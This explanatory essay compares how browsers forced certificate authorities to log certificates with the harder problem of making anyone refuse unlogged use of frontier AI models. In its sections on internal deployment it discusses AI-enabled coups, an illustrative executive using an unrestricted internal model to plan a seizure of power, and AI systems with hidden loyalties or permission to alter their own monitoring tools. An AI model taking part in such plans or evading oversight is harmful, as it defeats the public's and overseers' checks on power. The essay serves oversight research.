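# Who could refuse unlogged use of frontier AI models?

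## How did browsers make certificate logging compulsory?

A log of who uses the most capable AI models, and for what, could expose misuse by an AI company's staff or by a government, but only if it included the uses that matter. The people with the most to hide would have the most reason to keep their use out of the log. The web had a similar problem with certificates, the files websites use to prove their identity. In 2013, Google engineers published an experimental protocol for recording certificates in public logs, called Certificate Transparency. At first, the companies that issue certificates could choose whether to take part. Logging became compulsory in practice when Chrome, and later Safari and Firefox, began to reject certificates without proof of logging.

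### Certificates and the authorities that issue them

A certificate assures someone who opens a bank's website that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank. transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* defines it as a link that a certificate authority makes between a cryptographic key and a web domain. The authority is an organisation that checks whether an applicant controls the domain and, if so, signs a certificate to confirm it. A browser accepts a certificate if a chain of signatures leads back to an authority on its list of trusted authorities.

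The length of that list is a weakness because any authority on it can usually vouch for any website, so an attacker needs to fool, bribe or break into only one. There are hundreds of root authorities, those at the top of the chain, and *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) calls each of them a single point of failure. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone who has a wrongly issued certificate for the bank's domain and can intercept traffic poses as the bank to the customer, and can read and alter everything that passes while the browser shows no warning. *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues) describes a 2011 case in which a widely trusted authority improperly issued a certificate for Google domains, and attackers used it against internet users in Iran. Browsers then dropped the authority, but domain owners had no dependable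 way to learn that such a certificate existed until someone encountered it.

### From precertificate to connection

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes a protocol meant to give domain owners that knowledge. It usually works as follows.

1. The certificate authority draws up a precertificate. This has the contents of the planned certificate plus a "poison" field that makes browsers reject it, so nobody can use it on a website. The authority signs it and sends it to several logs. The signature binds: wrongly issuing a precertificate counts as wrongly issuing the certificate itself.
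2. Each log checks that the signatures lead back to a known authority, which keeps out spam, and at once returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The SCT is the log's dated and signed promise to add the certificate to its records within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay, which is typically up to 24 hours.
3. The authority embeds the SCTs in the finished certificate and hands it to the website's owner.
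4. Within the merge delay, each log adds the entry to its public record and signs the new state of that record.
5. When a browser connects, the website presents the certificate with its SCTs. The browser verifies the signatures with the logs' public keys, which it already holds, and breaks off the connection if too few are valid.
6. Monitors, which anyone can run, download new entries and look for certificates that a domain's owner did not ask for.

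An SCT is one kind of log receipt, a log's signed statement that it has recorded or will record an entry. The fifth step is quick because the browser does not contact the log. Stark and colleagues found that Chrome took a median of 1.1 milliseconds to check SCTs in September 2018.

The public record is a Merkle tree, a structure that makes later tampering visible. The log's software computes a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if the entry changes. It then hashes the fingerprints together in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single root hash is left, which the log signs. To prove that a tree of *n* entries contains a given certificate, the log supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path from that entry up to the root. This takes at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ hashes, or about thirty for a billion entries. Anyone can recompute the root from the certificate and these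 hashes, and check that it matches the signed root. A similar proof, of at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, shows that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged. A log that deletes or rewrites an entry cannot produce this proof for anyone who kept the older signed root.

Browsers don't use most of this machinery. None of those Treitz examined requests proof that a log has included a certificate, partly for speed and partly because the request would reveal to the log which sites a person visits. They rely on the log's promise instead, so a dishonest log could sign an SCT and never add the entry, or show one version of its tree to monitors and another to everyone else. Chrome partly addresses this by letting users opt in to sending a sample of the SCTs they encounter to a Google service, which checks that the logs added the promised entries. Treitz formally analysed whether the evidence these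 arrangements produce always identifies the guilty party after an attack. The basic system's evidence did so only if the log was assumed to be honest. Google's auditing could remove the need for that assumption, but a rival proposal, in which participants compare the signed roots they have seen, could not.

In the discussion under *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025), Dana Keeler of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, described the browser as treating signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) simply as counter-signatures. Strictly speaking, a browser enforces only that independent log operators have signed for a certificate. To hide a bad certificate, an attacker would need an authority to issue it and several log operators to break their promises to record it.

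### Logging before the deadline

The abstract of the 2013 protocol already stated the intent that browsers and other clients would eventually reject unlogged certificates, "effectively forcing CAs to add all issued certificates to the logs". At first, nothing forced them to do so. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) found that few certificates appeared in the logs early on, and that these came mainly from Google and the authority Go Daddy. Certificate authorities and their customers had reasons to avoid logging, since a public log reveals the names of internal systems and gives competitors information about the business. The researchers later showed with decoy domains that strangers began scanning a newly logged name within minutes.

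Google started with a mild penalty. Chrome used to display the site owner's name beside the web address if the site had an extended-validation certificate, a more expensive kind for which the authority also checks the owner's legal identity. From 1 January 2015, Chrome displayed the name only if the certificate was logged. Google had announced the plan in September 2013, but according to Stark and colleagues, most authorities began embedding SCTs in these certificates only in the last month before the deadline. Unlogged certificates still worked, so a few authorities never made it their practice. Verizon's Cybertrust business left SCTs out of 8,550 of the 8,556 extended-validation certificates it issued between January 2015 and July 2018.

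Symantec, then a major certificate authority, gave Google a reason to go further. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, described how Symantec had admitted to issuing 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the domains' owners, who included Google and the browser maker Opera. Within a few minutes, Google's staff found more that Symantec's inquiry had missed, using only the logs, which were still incomplete. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, and this time Chrome would reject any that were not logged.

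*Announcement* (Sleevi, 2016) set the general rule on 24 October 2016: Chrome would trust certificates issued in October 2017 or later only if they were logged. Doug Beattie of GlobalSign, a certificate authority, replied that losing the extended-validation label was a small penalty for some customers, but losing trust was much more severe. Bruce Morton of Entrust, another authority, asked whether the policy would still allow unlogged certificates. Sleevi answered that authorities could still issue them, but Chrome would not trust them by default.

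Sleevi (2017), in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, then postponed the date to April 2018, chiefly so that other browser makers could work out compatible rules of their own. The extra six months would also give log operators time to build more robust logs, server developers time to add features, and companies time to prepare controls for their internal sites.

How far had logging spread by then? Scheitle and colleagues call its use by authorities after the 2016 announcement relatively weak, and date the surge to March 2018, a month before the new deadline. That was when Let's Encrypt, one of the largest issuers, began to log more than two million precertificates a day. Traffic gives a rosier picture, because popular sites weigh more. In the week ending 1 February 2018, Stark and colleagues found, 63.2% of the encrypted connections that Chrome evaluated met its logging policy, although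 for most certificates nothing yet required it. (On the network of the University of California at Berkeley, where Scheitle and colleagues counted connections from all software over the preceding and following months, the share with any SCT was about a third.)

The 63.2% compliance was only partly voluntary. Stark and colleagues grouped the compliant sites among the 10,000 most popular by the likely reason they complied, with some overlap between groups. Symantec's certificates, which had to be logged, accounted for 26.8% of these sites, extended-validation certificates for 13.4%, and certificates from GlobalSign, which had started logging early in anticipation of the deadline, for 10.3%. The largest group, 42.4%, used Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages on behalf of their owners. Cloudflare logged the certificates it served, although browsers didn't require this for most of them.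 One well-placed company could therefore bring many sites into compliance by choice. In a broader sample of nearly two million websites, only 36.0% of those with working encryption complied.

Unlogged certificates matter more for security than these percentages suggest. A careless or corrupt authority could be one of those that did not log, and an attacker has no reason to use a logged certificate if the browser also accepts unlogged ones.

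### Chrome, then Apple, then Firefox

In February 2018, O'Brien gave certificate authorities final notice in *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome* (2018). Chrome would require logging for certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Older certificates would keep working until they expired, which spared millions of sites a sudden failure. Blocking began in late July 2018 with Chrome 68. Accounts of the rollout often date enforcement to April or May, but those dates refer to when the affected certificates were issued.

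The requirement broke very little. In the week ending 2 September 2018 it applied to 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those complied. Stark and colleagues credit much of this to the design, which let a small number of certificate authorities do the work and required nothing of most website owners. Users clicked past 49.0% of the warnings about missing SCTs, compared with 28.2% of all certificate warnings that Chrome let them bypass. Eight of the ten sites that caused the most such errors belonged to governments. In 19% of the complaints that the researchers read on Chrome's help forum, users said the site worked in another browser, and one had downloaded a rival browser and was starting to like it. A browser that alone refuses unlogged certificates risks losing users, and those who leave also lose the protection.

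Apple removed much of that risk within months. Spann and Basile (2018), in *Apple Program Updates*, told certificate authorities in June that Apple would require logging for certificates issued after 15 October 2018, with enforcement late that year. DigiCert's *Apple Announces Certificate Transparency Requirement* (2018) told customers that the rule applied to all of macOS and iOS, not just Safari, so iPhone apps would also refuse connections that used unlogged certificates. Ristić (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge After Apple's Update*, judges that Chrome's market share had already made logging effectively mandatory for every public website, though authorities technically had no duty to log.

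Firefox followed on 4 February 2025, when version 135 began enforcing the requirement on desktop computers. By then website owners had to do almost nothing, because a site that worked in Chrome and Safari would normally work in Firefox too. Mozilla used Google's list of acceptable logs rather than drawing up its own.

### What browsers refuse today

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* still follows the approach that Sleevi set out in 2016. An authority can issue an unlogged certificate without breaking the rules of Chrome's programme for authorities, but the certificate fails when Chrome checks it. The check applies to certificates from publicly trusted authorities, which a browser or device accepts without special set-up. If a site's main page fails the check, Chrome shows a full-page warning with the code "ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED". If only an image or script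 on the page fails, that part does not load. Google's *Certificate Transparency* documentation for Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, lists certificates from a private authority that a company has installed on its own machines as exempt. A company can also switch off the check for chosen domains on devices that it manages.

A certificate with a lifetime of up to 180 days now needs embedded SCTs from two different logs, and a longer-lived one needs SCTs from three. In both cases, at least two organisations must run the logs, and at least one log must still be in good standing when the browser checks. According to Treitz's comparison, Safari and Firefox require the same numbers. The original policy required two to five SCTs, depending on the certificate's lifetime, including one from a log run by Google.

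Chrome also stops requiring SCTs once its newest list of recognised logs is about 70 days old. Google publishes a new list every day, so this affects only copies of Chrome that have received neither an update nor a new list in that time. Those copies accept unlogged certificates again. Engineers call this failing open, which means allowing a connection when the software cannot complete a required check, whereas a system that fails closed would block it.

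Chrome fails open because new logs keep appearing, and a browser with an old list would not recognise their signatures and would turn away properly logged websites. Something close to this happened in the autumn of 2016, when a bug made outdated copies of Chrome show errors on large numbers of compliant sites. Because of the timeout, the operator of a new log also knows how long to wait before its SCTs are safe to use everywhere. However, anyone who can cut a machine off from updates for ten weeks can also switch off its logging check. Firefox uses the same limit as Chrome. Apple's devices stop enforcing the check sooner, after 60 days in which they cannot confirm that they have the latest list, as Apple's Bailey Basile explained in reply to Tong (2026), *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy*.

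### Three kinds of record

When Google criticized Symantec in 2015, it also demanded that an outside auditor check whether Symantec's internal audit log was reasonably protected from modification, deletion and tampering. Symantec had records, but outsiders could not tell whether they were intact. Logs differ greatly in whether outsiders can check this.

A retained record is a copy that somebody keeps for a time. For AI, it is a copy of users' prompts and the model's answers, kept by the model's provider, the company hosting it or the customer. Whoever controls the storage may be able to edit or delete the copy unnoticed. A tamper-evident log adds a structure such as a Merkle tree, so that anyone who holds an earlier signed root can detect a change or deletion. Its entries can stay secret because the root hash does not reveal them. A public log is one that anybody can read, but this does not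 by itself stop its keeper from quietly revising it. Logs that are both public and tamper-evident, such as those of Certificate Transparency, are called transparency logs.

None of these guarantees that the record is complete. A Merkle tree can expose the removal of an entry, but it can't reveal an entry that nobody submitted. In Certificate Transparency, the browser closes that gap. It is the relying party, meaning that it receives the certificate and decides whether to accept it. Because it rejects certificates without SCTs, anyone who keeps a certificate out of the logs ends up with one the browser won't accept. A refusing party is anyone who blocks or rejects something because it lacks a log receipt, whether or not they would have relied on it themselves.

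### Terms for AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a readable copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Inference is running a trained model to get an answer or an action. Unlogged use is inference with no entry in the required log.

Most people use frontier models as customers, through a service that the developer or a cloud company controls. Privileged access means use by people with more rights than a customer, such as employees who can remove a model's safeguards or copy its weights.

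Whether an outsider could verify any of this depends partly on two hardware security features. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's own operator cannot read or change. Remote attestation is a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software a machine is running. Someone far away can check the signature instead of relying on the operator's word.

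## Why does no one refuse unlogged AI use in the way browsers refuse certificates?

Engineers already know how to build a tamper-evident log of AI use. *Right to History* (2026) describes one for AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) and cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents software that issues receipts for an AI system's policy decisions. However, this software is only a local evidence mechanism and lacks the public monitoring that certificates have.

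Making sure that every use reaches the log is harder. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) leaves that job to the system around the log. Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of transparency logs, finds that if the cryptography is sound, the remaining threat to logging is an operator who interferes with what reaches the log. At an AI company, that operator employs the people whose use most needs recording.

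### Five conditions behind the browser's refusal

Browsers overcame the same problem with certificates because five conditions held at once.

1. Someone sees the item before it takes effect. A website has to present its certificate at the start of an encrypted connection, and the page does not load until the browser has examined it.
2. Whoever sees it is neither its maker nor the party using it. An authority makes the certificate and a website uses it, but the browser works for the visitor, whom a false certificate would harm.
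3. A receipt is cheap to check. The browser verifies a few signatures with keys it already holds.
4. Refusal destroys the item's value. A public certificate exists to be accepted, so one that browsers reject is worthless to an attacker.
5. The refuser covers so much of the market that nobody can avoid it. According to Cloudflare figures in TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), Chrome carried 68.6% of human web traffic in the third quarter of 2026 and Safari 17.8%. A website that both reject loses most of its visitors.

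Honest website owners also had reason to help. From September 2017, as Stark and colleagues describe, a website could ask Chrome to require SCTs for its certificates before it required them for everyone. Some high-value sites did so because a forged certificate would have let an attacker impersonate them.

### Testing a model's answer

A model's answer goes straight to the person who asked for it, so there is no intermediary to demand a receipt. The person has no reason to demand one either, because the answer is just as useful without it. Even on the web, the check is weaker when people want to reach the site behind the warning. Chrome's users clicked past about half of its warnings about missing SCTs, but Stark and colleagues found that they clicked past only 4.9% of its warnings about phishing and malware. Many people will evidently ignore a missing receipt if they see no other sign of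 danger.

Rejecting an answer would not make it useless either. Suppose a log signed a hash of every answer, so that anyone could check whether a given text matched an entry. Changing one word changes the hash, so a paraphrase of a logged answer would look the same as an unlogged answer or something a person wrote unaided. A paraphrased plan still works, and code still runs after someone renames its variables. A certificate becomes invalid if a single character changes, because the authority's signature no longer matches.

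Fast checking is the one condition that AI use could easily meet. In September 2018, 99% of Chrome's SCT checks took less than 13.3 milliseconds, while validating the certificate took 88 milliseconds on average. A similar delay would hardly matter to someone waiting several seconds for a model to write. AI use would need many more receipts, because an authority logs a certificate once and the website then uses it for weeks or months, while every prompt would need its own entry. The extra entries would make the log more expensive to run, but they wouldn't make each check slower.

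Nobody who reads AI answers has a position like Chrome's. Scheitle and colleagues call Google's control of a large part of the browser market unique, and Stark and colleagues concede that Certificate Transparency might have failed if only smaller companies had backed it. Google designed the system, ran some of the logs and owned the dominant browser, so it had both a reason to sustain logging and the means to require it. Hicks warns that this example "does not generalise well", because designers of transparency systems often lack the incentive, money or influence to make them succeed.

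The provider can partly make up for this with ordinary customers. Because it runs the model on its own servers, it can refuse to answer until a log has acknowledged the prompt. A customer who objects has to go to another provider or use a model whose weights are public. This check does not protect the public from unlogged use by the provider's own staff.

Certificate Transparency leaves out in-house use too. Chrome exempts certificates from a company's private authority, and according to Google's Chromium documentation, the logs do not accept them. Apple lets administrators relax its rule for internal servers, since an organisation may be unable to reveal that those servers exist. These exceptions are tolerable because a private certificate works only on devices set up to trust it. If an AI company exempted its in-house use for similar confidentiality reasons, that use could still affect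 people far outside the company.

### Why insiders matter

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines internal deployment, which means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues expect such periods to lengthen, and some models never to be released, because a company may gain more by using its best model to speed up its own research than by selling access to competitors.

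A company could pull ahead quickly by using an AI model internally to improve its algorithms. Suppose better algorithms normally cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, and the internal model raises that yearly gain from threefold to ninefold. A year's normal progress would then take half a year, because two threefold gains make a ninefold gain. The ninefold figure is only illustrative. Because the gain would come from better software, the company would not need to build the large new data centres that might alert outsiders.

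Staff may also use models without the safeguards in customer versions. Developers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Companies train this behaviour out of the models they sell, partly to protect their reputations, and Stix and colleagues argue that this incentive is weaker for internal use. They acknowledge that much of their account is speculative, because companies disclosed little about internal practice. They suggest that privileged access might go to the whole company, perhaps including contractors, to selected teams, or to a few leaders, in the extreme case only the chief executive. Restricting access means that fewer people could misuse the model, but also that fewer colleagues might notice misuse.

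Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. A traditional coup needs many people, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plan. Their reluctance has in effect been a check on unlawful power. AI could remove that check by doing enough of the work that the leaders would need far fewer people.

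Drawing on that report, Stix and colleagues list several routes. The plotters might build or exploit AI systems that follow illegal instructions because their rules are poorly written or because they have a hidden loyalty to one person. They might also take over automated military systems by hacking them, develop superior weapons in secret, or paralyse the other side's defences before resistance could form. In the researchers' own scenario, an executive and a few trusted colleagues receive unrestricted access to the next model and gradually shift from using it for benign purposes to using it to consolidate power.

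The argument depends on abilities and circumstances that a model's developer does not fully control. The AI would have to surpass top human experts at tasks such as persuasion, military command and hacking, and the danger is greatest if armed forces have already automated important functions. A country whose soldiers still operate its weapons by hand keeps more of the check that human soldiers provide. People who doubt that AI will replace enough people, or who think rival AI systems will defend the government equally well, will see less need to police insiders' prompts.

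### An insider's request from prompt to use

Suppose an executive with an unrestricted internal copy of a frontier model asks it to plan an unlawful seizure of power. The request covers which officials to win over, what to tell the public and how to disable the government's communications, including the code. A customer's version of the model might decline, but the internal copy complies. Someone could demand a log receipt at seven points.

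1. Access: whoever keeps the weights could release them only to software that logs every prompt. Technical locks on staff might enforce this, but a sufficiently senior executive may have the authority to waive them.
2. The prompt: the program in which the executive types could hold the prompt back until a log signs for it. The executive can switch to a program that doesn't.
3. The server: the software that runs the model could demand a receipt before it starts. The company's engineers wrote that software, and the executive can order a change or find someone with the right to make one.
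4. The machines: if the company rents its computers, the cloud host could refuse to run a model that does not log. The chip's manufacturer could design the chip to wait for a receipt. These are the first outsiders on the route.
5. The answer: the executive alone receives it and wants to keep it secret.
6. The copy: the executive retypes the plan as a memo and gives the code to an ally. Even if the answer came with a receipt, it stays behind.
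7. The use: officials receive orders, the public reads messages, and computers run the code. An official may refuse an order because it is illegal, but can't refuse it for lacking a receipt, because nothing shows that a model wrote it.

A demand for a receipt is therefore useful only before the model produces its answer. A certificate can be checked later, because a browser can reject an unlogged certificate after an authority has issued it. To stop unlogged inference, a refusing party has to control something the model needs to run, such as its weights, servers or chips. The executive's own company controls most of these, and if it also owns its data centres, there is no outside cloud host that could refuse to run the model.

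A receipt would give investigators a place to start and make the session harder to deny later, but it would not reveal the plot by itself. The log could record only who used the model, when and for how long, or a hash of the prompt that is useless until somebody produces the original. The executive could also describe the work as a study of how to prevent coups.

### When an agent acts on someone else's system

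Outsiders have a better chance of refusing unlogged use if the executive asks an agent to act as well as advise. Suppose the agent tries to pay an ally, upload code to a code-hosting service and open thousands of accounts on a social website. The bank, the code host and the website each receive a request before the action happens, and each could check a log's signature in milliseconds. None of them developed the model or gives it orders. If the bank refuses the request, the ally doesn't get the money.

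So an agent's action on an outside system can meet the first four conditions. Coverage is more doubtful, because an agent turned away by one bank can try another. If only one bank demands receipts, it may also lose customers to the others. Chrome faced the same risk until Apple followed. A requirement shared by the main banks or payment networks would be much harder to avoid.

Recognising the agent is the harder problem. Chrome requires SCTs for every publicly trusted certificate, so it does not need to identify who produced it. A bank receives payment instructions from both people and AI, and an agent that logs in with its owner's password can look like the owner. If the bank required a receipt for every payment, it would turn away people who had used no AI. If it required one only from agents that declared themselves, dishonest owners would not declare theirs. Some websites now require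 agents to sign their requests, but a signature that identifies an agent does not prove that anyone logged the prompts behind its actions.

The executive can also have the model write the instructions and then make the payment by hand, which keeps the agent out of the transaction. The bank can still refuse a suspicious payment on other grounds, as it could before AI. But the executive loses speed, because a person cannot open thousands of accounts or attack hundreds of computers as quickly as an agent can. Demanding receipts could therefore hinder plots that depend on mass automation, even if it did little against a plan that a few people could carry out themselves.

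Some of an agent's actions also involve no third party who could refuse them. Stix and colleagues describe how a company's internal AI systems might gain permission to change its code, its training data, and even the tools that monitor them. The company is then both sender and recipient, as with a private certificate. Armed forces are in a better position, because they could set their automated systems to reject any AI-generated order that has no receipt. An attacker who has broken into those systems might turn the check off, so the armed forces would have to protect it as carefully as the weapons.

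### Would deterrence and whistleblowers be enough?

Arguably, nobody needs to refuse unlogged use in advance. Companies rely on records, audits and the fear of a colleague speaking up to deter fraud by their staff, without physically preventing every case. Certificate Transparency offers some support for this approach, since Google's staff caught Symantec through the logs in 2015, when most certificate authorities could still choose whether to log. Hicks also argues that if logging is cheap and evading it is expensive, an honest company has lower costs than one that cheats.

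The Symantec case is weaker support than it first appears, because someone had entered the certificates in the logs, whereas a person planning a coup would try to leave no entry. The penalty also relied on refusal, since Google could threaten to have Chrome reject Symantec's unlogged certificates. And public information doesn't lead to punishment unless somebody reads it, understands it and has the power to act. Hicks cites research on English local authorities, where replacing formal audits with a duty to publish data weakened accountability.

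Timing matters even more. An employee who uses a model to steal from customers can go to prison years later, so a log may deter theft even if nobody reads it for a long time. But someone who takes over a government may control the police and the courts by then. Let *q* be the chance that somebody stops the plot in time, *G* the plotter's gain from success, and *L* the loss from failure. The attempt looks worthwhile to the plotter if (1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*. If *G* is nine times *L*, only a *q* above 90% will deter the plotter. A log helps only if it raises *q*, so someone outside the plot has to notice a suspicious or missing entry before the plot succeeds.

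Whistleblowers could raise *q* because they can speak while there is still time. If a whole company uses the model, hundreds of people might notice something odd. But Stix and colleagues worry about a small group bound by strict confidentiality agreements, using AI for work that would once have required human intermediaries and left a paper trail. They also suggest that a company could limit access in this way because it fears leaks, which would leave fewer witnesses even if no one was planning a coup. Still, the group may need engineers to keep the machines running, and one of them might talk.

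Deterrence is therefore most convincing against customers and junior staff, who can neither alter the records nor expect to escape punishment, and least convincing against leaders who decide who gets access and what the company records. Stix and colleagues recommend rules on who may use internal models and for what, with a dedicated team and an oversight board to enforce them through technical monitoring and human review. A compulsory log would make such rules easier to enforce, because an engineer who saw the model running without a log entry could report a clear breach without first finding out what an executive had asked it to do.

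## Where else do recipients refuse what is unsigned or unlogged?

Chrome rejects a certificate that lacks proof of logging, even if it is otherwise valid. Few other internet systems are as strict. Many check only a signature, which identifies who vouches for an item but doesn't stop the signer from signing things in secret. Some reject items with a faulty signature but accept items with none. Programmers, network operators, mail providers and phone makers have tried versions of Chrome's rule, with very uneven success.

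### Software packages

Go, a programming language developed at Google, comes closest to Chrome's approach. Programmers build Go software partly from modules of other people's code, which a tool called the go command downloads. The tool used to keep a hash of each module's first download and compare later downloads with it, so it could not detect tampering with the first one. Go's *Proposal* for securing public modules replaced this reliance on the first download with the checksum database, a tamper-evident public log of hashes. When a project first uses a module, the tool looks up the module's hash in the log, verifies a Merkle proof that the log contains the entry, and stops if the hash does not match the code it received.

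Go has made this check by default since version 1.13, released in 2019. The check is stricter than Chrome's, because Chrome accepts a log's promise to add an entry, while the go command requires proof that the entry is in the log. People who write modules don't have to do anything, because the database's server fetches the code and adds the entry itself the first time someone looks up a version. Users can turn the check off, and companies commonly do for private modules, which the server can't reach.

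The main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, npm and PyPI, support signed and logged packages but do not refuse those that are unsigned or unlogged. Both let publishers attach an attestation, a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a package. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, records these signatures in a public log. Someone who steals a publisher's password and uploads a doctored package normally could not produce a matching attestation, so an installer that required one could stop the attack.

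GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) offered provenance as an option that publishers turn on when they build a package. In April 2026, only six of the fifty most-downloaded npm packages had it. PyPI automated more of the work. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) said publishers who already used PyPI's recommended upload method would probably not have to change anything. Even so, just over 5% of the 360 most popular Python projects had attestations around the launch in late 2024, according to Sigstore, partly because a project gets one only when it next publishes a release.

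Trail of Bits' design left out installer checks, which would have made attestations matter. An npm installer that required attestations in April 2026 would have rejected 44 of the 50 most popular packages. With so few publishers attesting, no installer can sensibly require attestations, which leaves publishers little reason to provide them. Go avoided this problem because its server creates the log entries.

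### Internet routes and domain names

Internet networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach. A network can announce addresses that belong to someone else, by mistake or to intercept traffic. To guard against this, the holder of a block of addresses can sign a route origin authorisation, which names the network entitled to announce that block. Other networks can then perform route-origin validation, which compares each announcement with the authorisations and drops any that contradict one. Announcements that no authorisation covers still go through.

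Signing has spread quickly. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024) reported that by May 2024 more than half of routes using the older and more common type of internet address had authorisations. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* puts the figure for all routes at 67.16% in July 2026. Kentik, a network-monitoring company, reports that coverage in China rose from 4% to 81% within months.

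Checking has lagged far behind signing. Ipregistry cites earlier measurements in which only 12.3% of networks had full protection from invalid routes and 36.2% did not validate at all. APNIC, the registry that allocates addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, reports in *Routing security in APAC* (2026) that operators see little risk in signing but worry that filtering will drop legitimate traffic. That worry has some basis. Li found in *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* that thousands of routes still fail validation, with no meaningful decline, and traced many of them to leased addresses and opaque arrangements between carriers rather than to attacks. A network that drops those routes annoys its own customers, while much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere.

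Counting the networks that reject invalid routes understates the effect of rejection, though. Kentik found in an older analysis that few networks rejected invalid routes, yet those routes spread much less widely than valid ones. This is because a handful of very large networks carry traffic for everyone else, and an announcement they drop never reaches most of the others. One of them, Sparkle, began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026, joining Deutsche Telekom and Bell Canada, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating*.

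Adoption of DNSSEC has stalled for longer. DNSSEC lets a domain's owner sign the records that translate a name such as example.com into a numerical address. A resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can reject a record whose signature fails, but it accepts unsigned records if the owner never turned signing on. Roughly a third of internet users rely on resolvers that check signatures, but only about one .com name in twenty is signed. Signing also introduces a risk, because an owner who mishandles a change of keys can make the domain unreachable for that third of users. No major browser maker or resolver operator has set a date for rejecting unsigned names.

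### Email

In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that from February 2024 senders would have to prove that their email came from the domain it claimed. Gmail requires every sender either to sign each message or to publish a list of the servers that may send mail for the domain. Anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts must do both, and must also publish a policy on how to treat mail that fails the checks. Google began by temporarily turning back a small share of failing bulk mail, started to reject some of it outright in April 2024, and tightened enforcement again in November 2025. It reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024.

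The rule requires no log, so a spammer with a properly configured domain passes. It still shows how a recipient can deal with senders it cannot classify. Gmail cannot tell from a single message whether a person or a program wrote it, but its strictest requirements depend on how many messages a sender sends, which Gmail can count.

### Macs, Windows PCs and Android phones

An operating system is well placed to refuse software because every program needs it to run. Apple uses this position to require notarisation. A developer uploads a finished Mac program to Apple, which scans it for malware and issues a ticket for that exact build. When someone first opens a downloaded program, macOS looks for the ticket and blocks the program if there is none. Apple made this the default in October 2019, but relaxed the conditions for notarisation until February 2020 to give developers time to adapt.

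Apple's notarization ticket resembles a log receipt because it shows that a second party saw the software before anyone used it, but outsiders cannot audit Apple's records as they can a transparency log. A Mac's owner can also override the block in the settings, and a programmer can run software on the Mac where it was built without sending it to Apple.

Microsoft is stricter about drivers, the programs that control hardware and run with nearly unlimited rights. Since 2016, new Windows 10 installations with certain boot protections turned on have loaded new drivers only if Microsoft has signed them. Microsoft exempted many older drivers to keep existing hardware working. Attackers exploited this by installing old, validly signed drivers that contained security holes and using the holes to take control of the machine.

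Since 30 September 2026, certified Android phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have blocked ordinary installation of apps whose developers have not registered their identity with Google. Google started with seven app stores, its own and those of six phone makers or groups. It had given developers a timetable more than a year ahead, with early access from October 2025 and open registration from March 2026 (Google, 2025). *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the rule will extend worldwide in January 2027 and cover apps from any source. F-Droid, an independent app store, estimates that certified phones make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China (cited in The Hacker News, 2026).

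Users can still install an unregistered app through what Google calls the advanced flow, as Keverenge (2026) explains in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. It takes many steps, including a 24-hour wait that Simons (2026) describes in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*. The wait may well defeat a fraudster who is on the phone urging a victim to install something immediately, but it would not stop a phone's owner who is willing to wait for the app.

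### Signed requests from AI agents

Websites have begun to check signatures from AI agents. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes the main protocol. The company that operates an agent publishes a public key on its own domain and signs each request with the matching private key. The website, or more often a content network such as Cloudflare in front of it, fetches the public key and verifies the signature. The signature must name the website it is meant for and include an expiry time. The draft standard recommends an expiry no more than 24 hours ahead, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute. The signature covers a message's content only if the operator adds a hash of that content.

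Big companies support the protocol, but few agents use it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Six of the 30 presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Rijo adds that Amazon's agent platform now signs its browser traffic and that Google signs some of its agent's requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, did not take up the draft in a working group until 1 September 2026, 14 months after Cloudflare began using it.

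Agents lack a strong reason to sign because websites rarely turn them away for not signing. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), automatically lets verified agents through its web firewall. Akamai, a content network, lets each website decide whether to allow, delay, challenge or block them. Being recognisable can even be a disadvantage. Since 15 September 2026, the defaults in Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* have blocked recognised agents from pages with advertisements on new customers' websites. Cloudflare sits in front of more than 20% of the web, according to *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults*, so an honest agent may lose access to many pages that an agent posing as a person can still read.

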